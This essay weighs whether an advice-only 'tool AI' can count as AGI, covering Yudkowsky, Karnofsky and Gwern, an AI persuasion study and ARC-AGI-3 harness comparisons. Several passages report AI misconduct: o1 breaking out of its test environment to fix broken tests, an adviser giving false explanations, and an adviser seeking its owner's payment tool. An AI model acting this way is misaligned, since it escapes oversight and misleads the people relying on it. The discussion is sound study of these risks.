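Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that a tool AI would need nearly the same machinery as an agent and would raise many of the same dangers. He did not claim that a tool AI would be less intelligent than an agent.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to build the four parts of Karnofsky's design, which would infer what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good option without checking every possibility, and explain the choice. An agent would need all but the last. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning part involves. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. A system that gave better answers than that would have to do original computer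 science. If Yudkowsky is right, building a good enough adviser means building nearly everything in an AGI, which supports Karnofsky's view of what counts as AGI but weakens his case on safety.

The safety problem with a system that only advises lies mostly in its explanations. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of sequences, too many for any player to read. Its designers would have to make it select a shorter explanation and decide what makes one explanation better than another. If they score explanations by the outcomes they lead to, a false one may score highest. For example, an adviser that scored well whenever a joinery business paid its bills early might falsely tell the owner that the timber merchant was about to sue.

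Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, and a car adjusts its own fuel mix. He argued that people notice the programs that give them a choice and overlook the rest. Later AI systems have not fully matched either man's view. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky expected, but developers then built the same kind of model into agents such as Astra.

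Language models also complicate Karnofsky's condition that the calculation must be a separate step. The joinery's owner can take away the payment tool, so she still decides whether the system only advises or also acts. But no programmer wrote down the parameter P inside the model, and nobody can confirm from the code that the model has no goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This single case does not establish a trend, but it shows that training a model to solve problems can produce initiative that nobody asked for, which would remain even if the owner took away the payment tool.

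### The reduction argument

Karnofsky's two programs differ only in their last step, which suggests a short argument that an adviser and an agent do not differ in intelligence:

1. In any situation, the adviser can answer the question "What should be done next?" as well as the agent would choose.
2. A person or a program carries out each answer exactly and in time.
3. The adviser receives the result before it answers again.
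4. The person or program that carries out the answers contributes no intelligence.
5. The adviser and its relay can therefore do whatever the agent can do, and the intelligence was all in the adviser.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a proof that an agent can do at least as well as an adviser and its relay. An agent can always choose to only talk, so it can match any adviser, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from its experiments. The reduction argument implies the reverse, that an adviser and its relay can do at least as well as an agent. If both arguments are sound, the best results each can achieve are equal. If any premise of the reduction fails, the agent may do better.

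The reduction works well for the joinery because "Pay £450 for the hinges and screws" and a payment call for £450 contain the same decision. The owner could type the payment into the bank's website, or a short script could turn the adviser's list into payment calls. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the adviser received no reward because the banking program ignores prose. With the script, it would receive the full reward, and the adviser and script together would be an agent, as the argument predicts.

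The premise that the adviser can always answer is more demanding than it seems. "Query the duplicate invoice" is good advice, but it leaves out whom to contact, which order number to quote and what to do if the merchant insists that there were two deliveries. If the owner works these out herself, she supplies some of the intelligence, and the premise that the relay contributes none is false. An adviser meets the standard only if someone who knows nothing about bookkeeping could follow its answers to the end. Some steps can't be carried out from verbal instructions at all. A skilled joiner adjusts the pressure on a plane many times in a stroke, too quickly for spoken instructions to help.

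Even if every answer is complete, the argument can fail because of delay or missing feedback, or because a system that cannot try things never learns enough to give the right answers.

### Delay

Suppose a job takes 2,000 steps, the model needs two seconds to produce each one, and a person needs 30 seconds to read each answer, carry it out and report the result. Suppose also that the actions themselves take no time. The relaying then takes 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 seconds, or about 16.7 hours, which is just over two eight-hour days.

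| Arrangement | Model's time | Person's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.1 hours | None | 1.1 hours |
| Adviser with a person as relay | 1.1 hours | 16.7 hours | 17.8 hours |
| The same, with a model that answers instantly | None | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours |

The person makes the job take 16 times as long, and a faster model barely helps. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to explain why people in the loop become a bottleneck. If one step takes a fraction p of the total time, speeding up that step can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Here the model takes 4,000 of the 64,000 seconds, so p is 0.0625 and the limit is about 1.07. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading program, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed.

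People also make slips. If the relay makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, it will average two over the 2,000 steps of this job, and the chance of making none is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. Gwern describes the same problem in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players left most of the work to the programs but still helped a good deal by choosing among the suggested moves. By about 2007, players' own errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

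The delay does not make the adviser's answers worse. If the task can wait, as an invoice usually can, the result after 17.8 hours is the same as the agent's after 1.1. The reduction fails when the situation changes before the relay has finished, as when a driverless car needs to brake and the advice arrives 30 seconds later.

Gwern concludes from the delay that businesses that use agents will outcompete those that keep a person in the loop, because customers want to arrive at their destination more than they want good directions. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down. Concern about handing over control could slow it further. Even if he is right, he is predicting which systems people will buy, which is a separate question from how intelligent those systems are. A consultant can be brilliant and still work too slowly to keep any clients. The prediction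 affects whether a system counts as AGI only under a definition such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires the system to do economically valuable work.

### Feedback and learning by trying

Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, but he let it recommend what further data to collect and was willing to give it some simple, safe ways to collect data itself. Someone still has to tell it the results. If an adviser had to write its whole plan in advance, and every step could turn out in two ways, a ten-step plan would have to cover 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories. A 20-step plan would have to cover more than a million, and a 2,000-step plan would be impossible to write. An adviser that is told what happened after each step needs to answer only for the history that occurred. A judge who compares an agent with an adviser that gets one question and no follow-up is therefore measuring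 the lack of feedback, and may mistake it for a lack of intelligence.

Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, and that agents will therefore be better than advisers even at giving answers. He uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from, how to design the next network and what to try in the outside world.

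Choosing what to look at or try can save a lot of work. Suppose the joinery wants to know the smallest load, in whole kilograms, that breaks a new type of shelf. The answer lies between 1 and 1,000, and each test shows only whether a shelf breaks under a given load. If the joinery fixed all its tests in advance, it would need 999 to be certain of the answer. If it chooses each load after seeing the last result, it can start near 500 and halve the range each time, so ten tests are enough. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result for machine learning, in which a system that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them.

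But the adviser can get this benefit without touching a shelf. It picks a load, a carpenter tests it, and the adviser picks the next. At the earlier rate, relaying ten steps takes five minutes, plus the time to load the shelves. Most of Gwern's examples are even less of a problem for the adviser, because concentrating on part of an input or computing for longer changes nothing outside the system. An adviser can make all of those choices without taking an "action" in the narrower sense used here. Those examples support a claim about the value of choosing, and only the remaining ones support a claim about the value of acting.

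Gwern's strongest example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then played against itself and became better than any person, partly because it reached positions that never occurred in the human games. Nobody could relay that much practice, since a million moves at 30 seconds each would take 347 days without a break. Gwern adds that records of expert behaviour lack the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system that has learned only from such records may be unable to recover from one.

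AlphaGo, however, practised in simulated games before anyone played against it. Once trained, it could have only recommended moves to a human player. Its history supports Chai and Railton's argument that trying things can be essential while a system learns, but it doesn't show that the finished system must be free to act on its owner's behalf. The exception is a task that is new to the system and that nobody can simulate. An adviser must learn such a task while advising on it, and it learns only as fast as people carry out its experiments.

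Language models are partial evidence against Gwern's argument, because much of their breadth came from predicting a fixed body of text. He notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate agents after training only on such prediction, which he takes as a sign that a supposed tool AI may have an agent's abilities hidden inside it. GPT-3's imitation is equally a sign that a system can acquire those abilities without acting. Most of his machine-learning examples date from 2014 to 2021, so they can't show how much a model like Astra gains from practice.

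### Whether advice changes anything by itself

Karnofsky's case also depends on the idea that an adviser has no effect on the world until someone decides to act on its advice. Gwern objects that Google Maps, the original example of tool AI, already changes traffic because so many drivers follow its routes. It can make traffic worse through an effect called Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a navigation app shows drivers an alley that joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second and takes almost no time to drive. Using both narrow roads is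 now faster for each driver, whatever the others do, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it. Everyone therefore takes the alley, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The app's advice was the best available to each driver, but it made every journey 15 minutes longer, even though the app itself took no action.

In that example the drivers want the advice. A harder case is an adviser that changes what people want or believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had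 six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human opponents had good reasons to try hard. The researchers found their best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They let these debaters choose the topics, paid them for preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000.

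| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. The lead of 4.1 points comes from a separate analysis that put the AI 6.0 points ahead before coaching, so the debaters improved somewhat more than the table suggests, but the improvement was still too small to distinguish statistically from none.

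The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A slow adviser therefore also has less influence on the person who decides, an effect that the relay calculation does not include.

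The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for it. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI thus increased donations more than three times as much as the professionals did, using only text.

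In the three attitude experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake, so an owner deciding whether to pay a £3,200 invoice has more reason to check.

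The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which limits how far the results apply to advisers in general. Karnofsky's tool has no such instruction, and the experiments don't show that it would start manipulating people by itself. They do refute the assumption that text has no effect until a person independently decides to act on it. They also show that an adviser can be hard to distinguish from an agent. A chatbot instructed to raise money pursues that goal through a series of messages, and the money has been transferred by the end of the conversation. Whether it counts as an adviser or an agent depends on whether it is judged by its outputs or its effects.

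### The answer under each group of definitions

Under definitions that count only cognition, an adviser can be AGI. The reduction argument supports this for tasks where the system can give complete answers and those answers can be relayed fast enough. Yudkowsky's view that an adviser and an agent would be much alike inside also supports it. Gwern has shown that a system may need to try things to become that good, but this is a point about its training. Anyone judging an adviser should still check whether the definition they are using lists an ability to act among its mental faculties, as Burnell and colleagues' definition does with computer control.

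This answer goes wrong when the person carrying out the system's steps does some of the thinking. The record will then contain corrections, such as an owner fixing an account number or ignoring a step that makes no sense. To check for this, the judge can have someone outside the trade follow the answers exactly and write down every point at which they have to make a decision themselves. If there are many, the person deserves part of the credit for the success.

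Definitions that require action exclude an adviser, however intelligent it is. The relay calculation is the best support for these definitions, because it shows that a system can know every step and still need 16.7 hours of someone else's time to get the work done. Their weakness is that the verdict can change overnight while the model stays the same. An adviser that knows every step becomes AGI once its owner connects a script to carry out its answers. The adviser might even suggest this itself. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an adviser looking for the best use of its owner's resources should consider that it is one of those resources. Asked for the cheapest way to pay suppliers every week, it might correctly recommend that the owner give it the payment tool.

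If intelligence is defined as success in environments, an adviser's messages count as actions. The persuasion experiments support this, since messages alone changed opinions and donations. The adviser loses reward when the environment changes faster than its messages can be relayed, or when it gets no feedback. It can also raise its score by being persuasive, so a judge should check whether its answers are accurate, regardless of whether anyone followed them.

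## Deciding whether tools count as part of the system

The joinery's model looked up the orders in the ledger to confirm that the timber merchant had sent two invoices for the same delivery. Without the ledger, it could only have suspected this. Someone who tests the model without the ledger may conclude that it misses duplicates, while someone who tests it with the ledger will conclude that it catches them. Both are right about what they tested, so a judge has to decide what counts as part of the system before looking at any score.

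| What the judge tests | What that includes at the joinery | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model and the text of the invoices | Finding gaps in the model itself |
| The model in a standard harness | The same model in a plain harness that every rival model also gets | Comparing models |
| The whole product | The model, its notes, the inbox, the ledger and the payment service | Predicting what will happen at the joinery |

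Testing a model always requires some software to pass it the question and collect the answer. Testing "the model alone" means that this software adds no search engine, code interpreter or stored notes.

### Testing the model alone

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tests weight ten mental abilities equally, make the best-developed case for leaving tools out. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another. In their view, these workarounds hide the weakness and make the system look more general than it is.

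Their main example is long context. Current models have little or no ability to store new experience, so developers put everything the model might need into its context each time. Suppose the joinery's invoices and emails come to 20,000 tokens a week (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model's context holds 400,000. The harness can include the firm's whole history for 20 weeks. In week 21 it has to drop something. If it drops an early note that the merchant sometimes bills twice, the model may start paying duplicates again. The method also wastes computation. Rereading the whole history every week takes 20,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 4.2 million, tokens over the 20 weeks, while reading each week's papers once would take 400,000. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need days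 or weeks of accumulated context.

Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is search, which they think hides two weaknesses. A model can't reliably recall facts from its own training and, more seriously in their view, it has no private memory that it can update. A search engine can find the capital of Australia, but not what the owner told the model last Tuesday. Developers can let a model search private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for learning from experience.

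Whether tools count as part of the system can change a score considerably, even when the model stays the same. GPT-5 scored 57% on the battery, with none of the 10 points for storing memories or the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. If a tester counted a notebook tool as part of the system, and the system earned full marks for storage as a result, the total would be 67%. If a search engine also eliminated the invented facts, the total would be 71%.

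One reply is that Hendrycks and colleagues allowed a workaround of the same kind. Many models write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and search as ways of masking a gap, but they tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can produce a chain of thought.

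A principle that separates the two is hard to find. The amount of computation doesn't separate them, because chain of thought takes a lot too, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 is often slow in its "thinking" mode. Being an add-on doesn't either, since they suggest that real long-term memory might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Their best remaining reason is that some workarounds stop working as the task grows, which a judge can test. In week 30, the owner could ask about something from week 2 without giving a hint, repeat this with 50 facts, and count the correct answers. If the notebook does as well as a bookkeeper's memory, a score of zero for storage reflects how the model is built more than how useful it is. A notebook may still fail with skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising a supplier's handwriting,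 so the test should include some of those.

Testing the model alone is therefore most useful for diagnosis. A judge who treats a gap in the model as a gap in the product is misusing the test. One sign of this mistake is that a system scores zero for memory even though it has remembered all of its owner's instructions for a year.

### Testing the whole product

By contrast, Burnell and colleagues' evaluation protocol calls for testers to assess the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. Their reasons are partly practical. Developers often keep the workings of their systems secret, and a tester may not be able to separate the parts. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system will perform with its tools. They add that the human brain also has modules with different functions. An AGI might consist of several models, each unimpressive by itself, and a test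 of only one of them would fail to detect it.

Burnell and colleagues admit that counting the harness is awkward, because it implies that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves the software around it. That is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history test taken with internet access shows how well a system searches but little about its memory. They have no general rule for whether tools count and recommend deciding test by test. For a system that will do a particular job, they also want a test of that job from start to finish.

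Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside. To avoid counting every library book as part of a reader's mind, they set conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it says without checking, and wrote the entries because he once accepted them as true.

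By these conditions, notes that the harness adds to the input of the joinery's model every time it runs are a good candidate for part of the system. The ledger is a weaker candidate because the model uses it only for certain tasks. A web search is weaker still because a careful system shouldn't rely on every result it finds.

The main objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), is that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but coffee can also affect his thinking without being part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa add that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items on a list best. This point carries less weight for AI, because a definition based on what a system can do need not require human patterns of recall. Their distinction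 between connection and membership is harder to answer. Not every ability a system can access is its own, and an evaluator who assumes otherwise may credit a model with work done by someone or something else.

In an extreme case, a product could secretly send every difficult question to paid human workers and pass almost any test of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues call this category "General Non-AI" and give the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks done by people. Software tools can also make a model seem more intelligent than it is. A judge can check for this by giving the same tools to a much weaker model. Suppose a strong model gets 60% of the joinery's tasks right alone and 90% with tools, while a weak one gets 20% alone and 85% with the same tools. The score with tools then depends mostly on the tools, so the 90% is poor evidence of the strong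 model's intelligence, although it is still a good guide to how the product will perform.

### A definition that requires tools to help

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes tool use part of the definition itself. His definition has nine requirements, called axioms, and a system must meet all of them. The axiom on tool use is:

E[Π(τ, A^M; B)] ≥ E[Π(τ, A; B)] + θ, averaged over tasks τ drawn from μ

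- τ (tau) is one task, and μ (mu) describes how often each kind of task comes up.
- A is the system without tools. M is the set of tools, such as search or code execution, and A^M is the system with access to them.
- B is the budget, which limits computing, memory, practice, time and tool calls.
- Π (capital pi) is the system's performance on one task, here on a scale from 0 to 1.
- E is the average over the tasks.
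- θ (theta) is the smallest gain that counts, and it must be greater than zero.

Access to tools must raise the average score by at least θ within the budget. Having a search engine is not enough, because the system must also use it at the right times and in the right way. Majumdar's breadth axiom applies to the system without M, so a weak model that passed every question to a better one would score much higher with that tool but still fail on breadth.

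The difficulty comes with very good systems. Suppose θ is 0.05.

| System | Average without tools | Average with tools | Gain | Meets the axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Improved version | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 | No |
| Perfect without tools | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

The improved version is better than the early one both with and without tools, but it no longer qualifies as AGI. Any system that averages above 0.95 without tools must fail, because it would have to average more than the maximum of 1 with them. A smaller θ would exclude fewer systems, but a system that scores perfectly without tools would still fail for any θ above zero.

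Majumdar has a partial defence, because he holds that a claim of AGI is meaningless without specified tasks and a specified budget. Some tasks, such as finding out this morning's bank balance, require a tool however intelligent the system is. If μ includes enough of these tasks, no system can score near 1 without tools. But then the verdict depends on how many of them the judge included. A better rule might accept either a gain of θ or a high score with tools, say 0.95. The improved version and the perfect one would both pass, while a system that could not use its tools would still fail unless it already did nearly everything well.

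### The ARC-AGI-3 experiment

The best evidence on how much the choice matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran one model through the same test in two harnesses. The test consists of small video games that the player has never seen, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. According to the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. The player receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help.

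The designers built the games from basic ideas such as objects, geometry and gravity, and avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, to teach the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To rule out success by luck, the designers required every level after the first to remain unbeaten in tests of up to a million random moves. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are reserved for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for its own evaluations.

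#### Scoring by moves

ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by counting moves. The score for a completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI earns 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. At launch in March 2026, an AI earned no bonus for using fewer moves than the human baseline. A restart counts as a move, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

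Later levels count for more. For example, suppose a game has six levels, the human baseline is 20 moves on each, and a level's weight equals its number. An AI completes the first four levels in 20, 40, 20 and 25 moves and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.64, 0 and 0. The weighted total is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 2.56) / 21, or about 34%, even though the AI finished two-thirds of the levels.

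The score counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning or tool calls. A system that can run code could therefore write a simulation of the game, try 10,000 moves in it, and then play the best 30, and only those 30 would count.

#### Two harnesses

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings. The costs in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

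| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

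The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 81 points. The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, where Astra with reasoning off scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

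The gain with reasoning off is puzzling, because there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. It may come mostly from compaction, but ARC Prize's figures do not separate the two features. It is also unclear why Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none in the Standard harness.

#### OpenAI's earlier result

OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness was holding back its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI obtained this result itself, with its own harness, and had an obvious interest in a higher score.

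OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from only a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for at most 42 grids. Long games go far beyond that. For example, ARC Prize published a note of Astra's from frame 708. ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also support OpenAI's account, because the same two features sharply raised the score.

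The figures are easy to misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had done this and gives Astra's like-for-like score as 62.7%. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, about 55 therefore separate the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and reasoning setting.

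#### Which harnesses are fair

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that he accepts general settings that a provider offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the report states the settings and the cost. He rules out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format.

An earlier result shows why Chollet excludes custom harnesses. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected what the makers had worked out about the first game. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such knowledge, so under Chollet's rule Astra's 99.9% is a fair result for the model together with its provider's software.

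Leaving out the harness does not exclude all outside help, because training can build that help into the model. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an older ARC test, ARC Prize found that the model's reasoning used the test's mapping of numbers to colours without being given it. ARC Prize concluded that the test was well represented in Gemini's training data. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

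#### Whether 99.9% means AGI

The argument for counting the 99.9% figure is that the human testers could remember their reasoning from move to move, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives it a handicap they didn't have. The argument for counting the lower figure, 62.7%, is that managing one's own memory is part of intelligence. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. By that standard, 62.7% falls short regardless of the result in the other harness.

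At the launch in March, when every model scored below 1%, ARC Prize warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. That warning applies to both harnesses. The score can still help in judging one part of AGI, the ability to learn unfamiliar rules from few attempts. For that purpose, the Standard harness is suited to comparing models, and the Provider Adapter is suited to assessing what Astra can do with the features that customers can switch on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses.

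### One model with and without tools

Neither of those harnesses let Astra run its own code. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, reports a 2026 result for Opus 5 with tools to search and edit files and run commands and scripts. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote 734 scripts, completed every level of 25 games and scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.16%.

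| | Official test of Opus 5 | Strands Agents' test of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| Who reported it | ARC Prize | The vendor of the harness |
| Running code | No | Yes |
| Record of the game | Limited | A full log that the model can search |
| Games | Semi-private | A set of 25, the number of public games |

The 70-point difference is probably too large to credit to tools alone. The harness also kept a complete log, and Astra's results show how much a better record of the game can help, even without code. The games differed too, and the public ones may be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them against an official 7.8%. Strands Agents presents its harness as the minimal one that developers use every day. But its published code converts the game's grid to text and prompts the model to list its moves in the game's own format, which seems to fall on the wrong side of Chollet's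 line. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has made a similar claim, that its harness took Opus 5 to the end of every level.

A controlled comparison would keep the games, log and budget the same, switch only the code interpreter on and off, and repeat each run several times. If the score rose from 80% to 95% with the interpreter on, the tester could attribute the 15-point gain to running code.

ARC Prize's observations of Astra suggest how tools help. It ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, as well as one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had given Astra these programs, so it is reasonable to credit Astra with them. ARC Prize still wants readers to treat the results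 as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Tools on the human side

A claim that a system matches people depends just as much on which tools the people may use. Morris and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with someone driving an old car without safety aids would be of little use to a regulator, because the realistic alternative is a person with modern driver assistance. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI in every test.

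Suppose a test at the joinery has 100 invoices, and the table shows how many each side processes correctly.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 85 | 97 |
| Bookkeeper | 90 | 98 |

The bookkeeper scores higher than the model when neither has software and when both do. The model scores higher, by 97 to 90, only when it has the ledger software and she works on paper. A headline that AI now outperforms bookkeepers could rest entirely on that unequal comparison. Someone interested in the model's own abilities should compare the scores without software, and an employer should compare the scores when both have it. A comparison with equal tools can still be unfair if the people have had no time to learn them, so testers should let them practise.

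An AI's score also depends on which people it is compared with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. At the launch, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of moves among the players who completed the level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) refers to an upper-median baseline. If the second-best player needs 20 moves and the median player 30, an AI that needs 40 scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median player.

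OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% does not represent average human performance. The average falls below 100% because slow players lose points quickly, fast ones gain nothing extra, and people who give up get no points for the remaining levels. If OpenAI's estimate is right, Sol's 38.3% was within 10 points of the average tester's score, although it looks like a clear failure next to 100%.

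### What a claim must state

Majumdar's argument that a claim of AGI needs its tasks and budget attached applies to more modest claims as well. At a minimum, a claim should state the model, the harness, the tools, the budget and the human baseline, along with the tasks. For Astra's highest score, that looks like this:

| What to state | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra with reasoning set to high |
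| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction |
| Tools | No code execution reported |
| Budget | $18,817 |
| Human baseline | Median moves of the players who completed each level, without a code interpreter or scratch pad |
| Tasks | The semi-private games |

The budget is the easiest of these to overlook because the score counts only moves. If the run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, Astra cost about $342 a game, roughly 19 times what ARC Prize paid a human tester who completed one (about $13 for attempting the game and another $5 for completing it). A definition that mentions economic value would have to take this cost into account, although it does not make Astra less capable.

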